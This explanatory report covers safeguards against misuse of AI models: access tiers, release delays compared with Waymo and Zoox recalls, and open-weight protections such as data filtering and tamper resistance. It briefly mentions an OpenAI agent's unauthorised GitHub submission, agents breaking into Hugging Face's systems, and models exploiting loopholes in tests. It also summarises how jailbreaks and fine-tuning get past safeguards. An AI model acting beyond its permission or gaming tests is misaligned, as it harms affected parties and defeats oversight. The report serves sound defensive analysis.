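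When developers remove safeguards, they usually add checks on the user. OpenAI verifies the identity of Daybreak users and requires legal statements about their work. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account much harder to steal. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. These precautions matter because anyone who stole a trusted account would get a model that refuses very little.

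Some defenders think the tiers are still too strict. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were getting high refusal rates from leading models. The Vanguard USA cites security researchers who say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own test gives the complaint some support, since Sol completed only 2% of advanced requests with Blue access. OpenAI says people who need help with advanced requests can apply for Red.

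### Harden first or respond quickly?

Developers have to decide how much protection a model needs before release and how much they can leave to later repairs. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned to give wide access to Mythos in February 2026 but waited four months to strengthen the model's safeguards. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it puts more emphasis on learning from limited use.

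The best argument for waiting is that a later fix can't recall information that has already spread. OpenAI quickly withdrew its agent's unauthorised GitHub submission, but several competitors had already seen the method, and a series of later record-breaking entries credited it. Nobody was harmed, but instructions for a weapon would be just as hard to recall. Amodei also worries that other developers will train models on Claude's answers and copy its dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and fixing Claude afterwards would not change those models.

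One reason to respond quickly is that tests miss problems. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and its agent failed in ways existing tests had missed. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, so another month of the same testing may reveal little. Anthropic does not expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, and AISI made progress towards one for Fable 5 in a brief first attempt. Anthropic therefore aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

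Delaying a model's release also hurts defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how two European Union cybersecurity bodies used several leading models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. Attackers could have found the same flaws while the models were unavailable. But access tiers weaken this argument for a fast public release, because a developer can give a model to vetted defenders months before everyone else.

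The value of waiting depends on how fast the developer makes repairs. In the earlier invented example, a published jailbreak added 0.02 successful attacks if the developer repaired it after one day, 0.11 after six days and 0.49 after 30. Suppose that four more months of work would cut the number of such jailbreaks in the first year from five to two, and that the jailbreaks appear far enough apart not to affect each other.

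| Time to repair each jailbreak | Successful attacks prevented by waiting |
|---|---:|
| 1 day | 0.06 |
| 6 days | 0.33 |
| 30 days | 1.47 |

A developer that can reliably fix jailbreaks within a day gains little from the delay in this example, though even a one-day fix is too slow to stop a project that needs only five answers.

Developers could provide better evidence on both sides. For each serious weakness found after release, they could publish how long attackers used it and what the attackers obtained, and ask independent testers whether another month of work would probably have uncovered it. If most of these weaknesses appeared only in real use, longer testing would have caught few of them.

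Measuring how long it takes to evade the safeguards before and after a delay would also help. The four months spent on Mythos would be much easier to justify if they raised that time from 10 hours to 100 than if they raised it from 10 to 12 (these figures are invented). Researchers could also use harmless stand-in projects to measure how many answers a novice needs from a model to succeed. If a handful is enough for some kinds of harm, being able to make repairs quickly doesn't justify releasing a model with weak safeguards against those harms.

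## How do self-driving fleets monitor, restrict and update their cars?

Companies that run driverless taxis also have to decide when to restrict a service and when a repair is good enough to lift the restriction. In the United States, much of this process is public. A company that finds a safety defect has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and explain how it will fix it. If the fix is new software, the report is called a software recall, and the company can update the cars without bringing them to a garage. Several recent examples come from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

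### From an incident to an updated fleet

A driverless car records what its sensors detect and how its software responds. The company can search these records for signs of trouble, such as hard braking or a missed stop. It also hears about incidents from police, schools and journalists.

Engineers can then replay the incident in simulation, running new software on the recorded scene to see whether the car would behave better. The replay becomes less reliable once the simulated car does something the real one did not. If it brakes earlier, the driver behind might have braked too, but the recorded driver carries on as before. The simulation therefore needs a model of how other road users react. Engineers can also change the scene, for instance by moving a bus or adding a pedestrian, to check that a fix works beyond the original incident.

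While a company looks for a repair, it can limit where and when its cars drive. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, which can exclude certain roads, speeds or kinds of weather. A company can usually narrow this domain on its own, but in California it needs permission to widen the domain. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an expansion in November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*.

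After new software passes its tests, the company sends it to the cars remotely, often to a few at first. Waymo took 12 days to send one urgent fix to about 3,000 cars.

The recalls of 2025 and 2026 involved five kinds of change:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Driving software | The car recognises freeway construction zones more reliably |
| Maps | Routes avoid fast roads that are likely to flood |
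| Weather limits | Cars stay out of an area during heavy rain |
| Permitted roads | The company suspends all freeway driving |
| Remote assistance | Staff can do more to help a car that has entered a construction zone |

The driving software corresponds roughly to a language model's weights, and the other four resemble the safeguards around a model. The match is loose because driving software combines learned models with ordinary code, and recall reports often don't separate the two. For example, Waymo has reported changing how its software predicts other vehicles' behaviour without specifying whether engineers retrained a model or rewrote a rule. Either kind of change applies everywhere the car drives and can affect situations nobody anticipated. A map change affects only the roads it covers, so staff can make it quickly and undo it easily.

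### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. WPXI (2026), citing the San Antonio Express-News, reports that Salado Creek swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later.

Waymo described its response in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its notice to the regulator, NHTSA. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software. All of them already had the restrictions, but Waymo was still developing the final repair on 6 May.

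NHTSA treated the restrictions as an incomplete remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it marked the report "Remedy Not Supplied" and told Waymo to file an amended version describing the repair. It also reminded the company that the law requires eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. At least on paper, these requirements prevent a company from making a temporary restriction permanent without notice.

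Waymo responded the same day, but it may have had an earlier warning. According to WPXI, crews had pulled another empty Waymo car from high water in San Antonio on 4 April. The chronology in the recall report starts 16 days later. If Waymo had imposed its restrictions after that incident, the car in Salado Creek might have stayed off that road.

The restrictions also did not keep every car away from water. Traffic Technology Today reported that in early May a Waymo car stalled on a wet road in Austin while human drivers in the next lane got through. That looks more like excessive caution than danger, but the car still blocked a lane. Forecasts and maps can only estimate where water will collect, so restrictions based on them will miss some floods and close some dry roads. Better driving software could assess the water in front of the car, so the permanent repair matters even when a restriction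 is in place.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo restricted freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026, and the second time it also needed to change the driving software. The dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as Waymo amended it on 2 July.

The problem began in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars drove past signs closing entrance ramps and into scheduled construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations identified and responded to closures.

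On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. The April repair had addressed only one way that cars could enter a construction zone. Better information about planned closures can keep a car off a closed ramp, but it would not necessarily stop the car from steering between cones to avoid another hazard.

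Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could find and address the root causes. On 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated 17 June, listed the freeway restriction as a temporary measure while Waymo developed the remedy. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated all the cars by 29 June.

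Waymo's new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo separately improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that enters one anyway. The combination is sensible because remote staff can limit the damage when the other two measures fail.

But the problem came back, and in November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed another recall because its cars may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo did not yet have a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries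 in these incidents and described the circumstances as unusual. The June update may have worked on the kinds of closure it was designed for but missed others, much as a filter rule can block one jailbreak but miss a variation.

On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars responded to police officers directing traffic by hand. One car had followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, so the fix was already in use when it filed the recall.

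### Smoke at a fire scene

A single incident can also lead to a recall of a whole fleet. On 20 June 2026, an empty taxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, encountered heavy smoke and drove into a fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. A remote worker then guided it backwards, and first responders placed cones across two of the three lanes.

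According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox searched for similar events and found none, but decided on 7 July to recall all 105 of its cars. It strengthened its measures for keeping them away from fires and released new software on 15 July. When Zoox sent NHTSA the first version of the report on 8 July, it could only promise that an update would follow.

Zoox had recorded only one such incident, but a fleet of 105 cars rarely drives into heavy smoke, so that record is little evidence of how often the software would have failed. A regulator can compare incidents from several companies, and Zoox's fitted a wider problem. According to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), the top US vehicle-safety official had warned the industry a week earlier about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and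 other first responders.

### The school-bus repair

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them too soon.

The fault came from an earlier software update. Waymo's cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known problems of this kind. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. It then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on. As with the flattering GPT-4o update, the problem came from combining changes that had each seemed reasonable.

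NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of how it repaired a fault in the way its cars responded to school buses. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the incident through its own monitoring, and the police had not issued a citation. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and identified the cause. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a repair without waiting for its next regular update. After tests that it calls successful but does not describe, it installed the repair on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known incident.

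NHTSA had already opened an investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and considered it likely that similar incidents had happened before.

#### Driving during school hours

On 20 November, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district had counted 19 incidents since the school year began. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

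Four days later, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a software repair, and whether it planned a recall. The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused to stop driving at those times (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that the repair in the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally before deciding on a recall. The company filed the recall on 10 December.

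The district's request would have kept Waymo off Austin's roads for just over eight hours each school day, a much larger restriction than avoiding flooded roads in a storm. But the danger was to children, and the district had little reason to rely on a repair that Waymo had only just finished installing. Waymo might have found a less disruptive compromise, such as keeping its cars off known school-bus routes during those hours. It had done something similar with flood-prone roads by the following spring.

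By 1 December, the district had counted 20 violations. Education Week (2026) reported 23 by late January. During the same period, Waymo said its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters every week.

#### When remote help gave the wrong answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined an incident from 12 January 2026 to which the November software repair was probably irrelevant. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

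The November update was meant to stop cars from moving off when the software classified them as obstructions. In this case, the car waited until a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. Waymo could reduce this risk by training its remote staff better, or by requiring a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. This requirement would delay some cars behind vehicles that aren't school buses, but only briefly.

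Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, so human drivers set a low standard in this situation. But unlike one driver's bad judgement, a software fault can appear in thousands of Waymo's cars at once.

#### The inquiry into the repair

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. Most of the incidents identified in its original investigation had happened after Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. NHTSA is now examining whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query remains open and covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

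Incidents continued after the update, so it did not end the problem. Most of the incidents happened after the update, but that is not enough to show that it failed, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the following year, 60 per cent would have happened after it, even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5.

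Waymo's statement about citations makes the timing of the incidents important. NHTSA has not published a breakdown by date, so the counts here are invented. If all 30 later incidents happened in the first four months, the rate would have fallen only from 10 to 7.5 a month. The November update would then seem to have had little effect, and later changes would deserve more of the credit. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence than a lack of incidents, since a car can pass a bus without anyone reporting it.

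Waymo was also driving more. Its cars passed 100 million total miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, so they drove as many miles in about seven months as in all the years before. The best measure would be the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus, along with the cause of each illegal pass. Waymo's cars record their encounters, so the company could probably calculate and publish this figure.

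### Crash rates and crash reports

None of the incidents in Waymo's school-bus recall report involved a collision, so they don't appear in the company's crash rate. In published comparisons, that rate is considerably lower than human drivers'. Kusano and colleagues studied 7.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their results as a rate of crashes with a reported injury 80% below the human benchmark and a rate of police-reported crashes 55% below it.

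In a peer-reviewed 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano's team extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Several of the researchers work for Waymo, so agreement from a different kind of data is valuable.

Insurance claims provide some evidence of how safe self-driving cars are. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in four cities. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared only with newer cars that have modern driver-assistance features, it still had 86% and 90% fewer, so its advantage doesn't come simply from having newer cars than the average driver.

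These results are compatible with the recalls because a fleet can crash much less often than people do and still have a dangerous fault in an uncommon situation. If school-bus encounters make up a tiny part of all driving, even a serious fault in handling them hardly changes a crash rate averaged over millions of miles. The fault would also show up in that rate only after cars had started hitting children.

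#### Matching incidents to miles

Dividing incidents by miles helps because a growing fleet will have more incidents even if each car drives just as safely. If a fleet has one injury crash per million miles and increases its driving from two to four million miles a week, its weekly crashes rise from two to four while the rate stays the same.

However, an incident rate is reliable only if the incidents and the miles come from the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared news-based records of self-driving incidents with 23.4 million miles driven in California. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time, while incidents per mile fell, but both trends were small enough to be due to chance. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. The study warns against reading much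 into this comparison because the incidents included near misses and came from several places, while the miles came only from California.

#### What companies must report

Federal crash reporting supplies many of the incidents for these calculations. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies that operate automated driving systems to report crashes to the agency. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and Waymo filed its report five days later. NHTSA then opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, including whether it had kept to the speed limit.

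After a news report, NHTSA opened an investigation into self-driving cars that passed school buses, and much of the later evidence came from cameras on Austin's buses. Crash reports would not have alerted the regulator to a car that passed a bus without hitting anyone, and regulators who rely on reports of harm will often miss the warnings that come before it.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses crash reports to compare the mix of crash types in driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. This doesn't require knowing how far each company drove, so the comparison can include every company that files reports. But the mix can't show whether crashes are becoming more or less common. If a company's intersection crashes fall from 40 to 10 and its other crashes from 60 to 40, the share at intersections drops from 40% to 20%. The share would also drop to 20% if intersection crashes rose to 100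 and other crashes to 400. Published lists of banned AI accounts have the same limitation.

### What language-model developers can learn

The recalls support restricting a service while engineers work on the repair, especially when finding the cause may take weeks. Times in this table run from the first incident in each company's recall report:

| Fault | First restriction | Repaired software on every car |
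|---|---|---|
| School buses | None during school hours, according to the Austin district | 56 days |
| Freeway construction zones | At least 9 days | 79 days |
| Flooded roads | Same day | Still in development after 16 days |
| Smoke (Zoox) | About 17 days | 25 days |

These repairs took much longer than Sangfor's classifier updates, which usually took less than a day. Some of that difference is justified, because a bad classifier update may block honest users for an hour, while a bad driving update can kill someone in seconds. Carmakers therefore have more reason to test slowly, and restricting the cars in the meantime lets them do so without leaving people exposed to the fault. Anthropic used the same approach when it blocked most biology questions at the launch of Fable 5.

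The school-bus and freeway cases also show why a company that fixes one cause of a failure should check whether the failure still happens. Waymo's cars could pass a school bus because the software misjudged the situation or because a remote worker gave the wrong answer. A user of a language model can also get a harmful answer through a jailbreak, an account with the wrong permissions or a misconfigured classifier. If staff test only the reported jailbreak, they may declare the problem solved while users still get harmful answers in other ways.

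Recall reports are useful partly because they follow a standard form. Each one records when the company learned of the fault, what it restricted, when it decided to act and when the repair reached the fleet. The regulator can reopen the matter later. OpenAI published a similar chronology for GPT-4o, but it did so voluntarily, and nobody required it to report again a year later. AI developers could use the same form to report serious jailbreaks, leaving out or delaying technical details so that attackers can't copy the jailbreaks.

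#### Roads do not fight back

The biggest difference between Waymo's repair for floodwater and a fix for jailbreaks is that attackers search for ways around the fix. If ten kinds of lane closure are equally common and an update handles nine of them, incidents should fall by about 90%. But if a developer blocks nine of ten known jailbreaks, attackers who keep trying can still use the tenth, and someone may post it online. The number of harmful answers could soon return to its old level.

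Past driving is a fairly good guide to how a repaired car will perform. Cities move cones, weather varies and some people deliberately obstruct driverless cars, but most of these changes have nothing to do with the latest software update. Tests on last month's attacks are a poorer guide to how a language model will perform.

Restricting one fleet also removes that fleet's danger without increasing the danger from others. If Waymo stops driving on freeways, that does not lead Zoox to send more cars there. If one AI company bans an attacker, however, the attacker can switch to another company's model, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did for questions that Claude refused.

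#### One owner controls the fleet

Waymo owns every car in its recalls, so it knows which software each one runs and doesn't have to persuade owners to install an update. When Waymo suspended freeway driving, no private driver could ignore the order. Companies that sell cars to the public have a harder task because they must notify owners and may depend on them to accept or arrange the repair.

A hosted language model resembles Waymo's fleet in this respect, and its developer can often change it much faster than Waymo can update its cars. But businesses build products on hosted models, and a change that makes a model safer may break those products. Waymo's passengers only need to arrive safely, so they are less likely to depend on a particular software version.

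#### Miles are easier to count than misuse

Requests are a less useful unit for measuring a language model's safety than miles are for a car's, because their risks vary more. Two cars driving the same mile in the same city face roughly similar risks, but one request may ask for a birthday poem and another for help with a weapon. The number of harmful answers per million requests can therefore fall simply because more people ask for poems. The number of harmful answers per thousand harmful requests would be more useful, but the developer doesn't know how many harmful requests there are.

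Crashes are also easier to notice than misuse of language models. They leave damaged cars, injured people, police reports and insurance claims, so researchers can check a company's records against other sources. Someone who gets dangerous help from a language model may act on it months later, in another country, without anyone learning that AI was involved.

Kusano and colleagues could also use human drivers as a benchmark, because people drive the same kinds of roads and the authorities record many of their crashes. There is no such benchmark for a language model's uplift, so researchers have to estimate it with volunteers, who may not resemble real attackers in skill and persistence.

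## What protection remains once model weights are published?

Waymo can take its whole fleet off the freeway because it owns every car. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such control over the copies, so most of the monitoring and repair described so far stops working. The remaining protection depends on who runs each copy and how the developer trained the model.

### What a developer gives up

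The developer can't see how people use downloaded copies and has no accounts to ban. If someone discovers a weakness, the developer can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, can't guarantee that users will adopt it. An attacker who benefits from the weakness will keep the old version.

The developer can't recall the model either. Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which puts off many casual abusers, but more determined people can look elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore describes the risk from publishing a dangerous model as persistent and irreversible. Theft of a closed model's weights could cause much the same problem, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft by December 2025.

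Refusal training stays in the published weights, but people who download them can often reverse it easily. Some models hardly need altering. The safeguards of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, rarely got in the way when AISI tested the models' hacking skills. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but according to The Decoder, government testers at AISI and CAISI similarly found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, helped with offensive hacking without objecting.

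### Copies run by a hosting company

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through hosting companies that run the models on their own computers and sell access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists versions of some open models that it accessed through two such companies, Fireworks and Together.

A hosting company can do nearly everything the developer of a closed model can. It can run classifiers on each request, keep logs, ban customers and replace a faulty version for all its customers at once. But several companies may host the same model, so an attacker banned by one can get identical answers from another. Price is unlikely to deter attackers either, since AISI estimates that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

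No hosting company can watch someone who runs a private copy of a model. The largest models need expensive servers, which keeps some people on hosted services, but this barrier does not last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards are a year or less behind the leading models.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data should protect published weights for longer than refusal training does, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing subject from scratch.

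In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards. They listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology and flagged any document containing at least two of them. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, or about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a classifier in the last phase of training to put harmless flagged documents back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

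The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. They had to fix the test first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. On a harder version that did not show the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

Next, the researchers tried to undo the protection with further training on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Protections added after the main training typically fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Companies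 often train open models on their own documents and could remove a safeguard this way by accident.

Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied by a user, and they did well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model gives limited extra help if the user could have found the same information with a search engine. It may give more help to a novice who can find the right paper but can't understand it.

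The study is good evidence that filtering lasts longer than refusal training. It does not show that a filtered model is safe to publish, because the questions measured factual knowledge and the models were too small to carry out long projects.

### Training a model to resist changes

Some researchers try to make a finished model hard to alter. In one approach, the developer simulates an attacker during training and adjusts the weights until the attacker's changes have little effect. But the developer can simulate only some of the possible attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one.

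*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two leading methods, TAR and SEAM, and reports that earlier researchers had already defeated them with simple variations on the expected attack. In the paper's own tests, which also covered three other defences, adding a further layer of training to TAR made it relatively more robust. But O'Brien and colleagues had decided not to use TAR, partly because earlier work had found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

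Results from different studies are hard to compare because researchers choose their own attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering. The tests include harmless further training as well as deliberate attacks.

Even a defence that survives thousands of steps may be cheap to attack. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one person has to succeed, because they can publish the altered copy for everyone else.

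Developers should therefore measure how dangerous a model becomes after someone alters it. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and reported that versions it had deliberately trained for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes this as the only known case of a developer reporting such a test before releasing a leading open-weight model. A good result can become outdated, since attackers may later find better training methods or connect the model to new tools.

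### How long a closed model keeps its lead

Since attackers can switch to an open-weight model, monitoring a closed model protects only the abilities that published models don't yet have.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, showed that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. AISI's hacking tests in July put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models tested in 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for GLM-5.3.

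*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general figures. It measures each open model's lag from the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score. The lag depends partly on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because it was still the best open model.

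| Measurement | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, general ability, October 2025 | Average of leading models | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | Average of leading models | About 4 |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 |
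| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the leading US open model | About 6 |

These measurements use different tests, so the table does not show whether the gap is growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests the gap could reach nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to advanced chips and US companies are making their models harder to copy through distillation. None of these figures covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

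Open models that lag closed ones by only a few months can also be much less capable. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Two of those, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown unusually large advances in April, and AISI did not claim to know when open models would catch up. By late September, Fasano and colleagues had reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on software by itself.

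Safeguards on a closed model prevent fewer attacks when its lead over open models is short. In the earlier invented example, safeguards cut successful attacks from about five a year to about one. If an equally useful open model with no working safeguards appears partway through the year, and attackers who start after that use it instead, the year's total rises to about 3.7 if the open model appears after four months, 2.7 after seven and 2.0 after nine. These totals are slightly low because attackers who had already started with the closed model could switch too.

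Each stronger closed model renews the lead over open models, so monitoring still matters for the newest abilities. It matters less for older abilities, just as blocking Fable 5's reported answers did little if weaker models could also give them. Open models can also weaken the safeguards of closed ones, because attackers can study the published weights for flaws that similar closed models may share.

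### The case for publishing weights

Defenders can use open models too, including for work that closed models refuse. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more.

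Researchers also need weights to study how models work and how to protect them. O'Brien and colleagues published their models' weights so that others could examine what filtering changes inside a model. One AISI team's work depends partly on access to weights.

Some users want privacy or control. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company, and the model won't change or disappear if its developer adopts a new policy. After the disputes over data retention and the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5, businesses have good reason to value both privacy and control.

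Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues that if a few companies controlled every capable model, they would decide which AI projects could continue. Its examples are a New Zealand broadcaster that makes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about poorer regions, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

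These are strong reasons to publish most models. But recognising cassava disease doesn't require a model that can break into a company's network, so many of the benefits would remain if developers withheld only the most dangerous models. The decision is harder for models such as GLM-5.3, because the same general skills make them both valuable and risky. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for.

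Henry Papadatos, who leads the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that Delangue's argument about defence is overstated. He said a ransomware group can change tactics within a week but a hospital can't. Defenders who can get verified access to a closed model also don't need its weights to be public, though smaller organisations may struggle to get that access.

### Deciding what to publish, and when

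One way to judge a proposed release is by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. This measure leaves out help that anyone can already get. But small increases compound. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 5%, the risk would end up 63% higher, even though every developer could call its own contribution minor.

Staged release can also help with open-weight models. A developer could give outside auditors full access first, then offer a hosted service, where monitoring and bans still work, and publish the weights only after testing altered copies. The developer could also publish a version without the most dangerous knowledge and keep the full version behind identity checks. Delaying publication helps only if competitors don't publish something equally dangerous first, which is an argument for common rules. According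 to Mozilla, the US government has debated banning open models and decided against it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk cover certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

Defences outside AI companies work whichever model an attacker uses. Bengio and colleagues list measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, requiring a second proof of identity at login, dividing networks so that an intruder can't reach everything, and keeping backups offline. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic used its lead to help defenders prepare by first offering Mythos Preview only to a selected group of them, who found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software.

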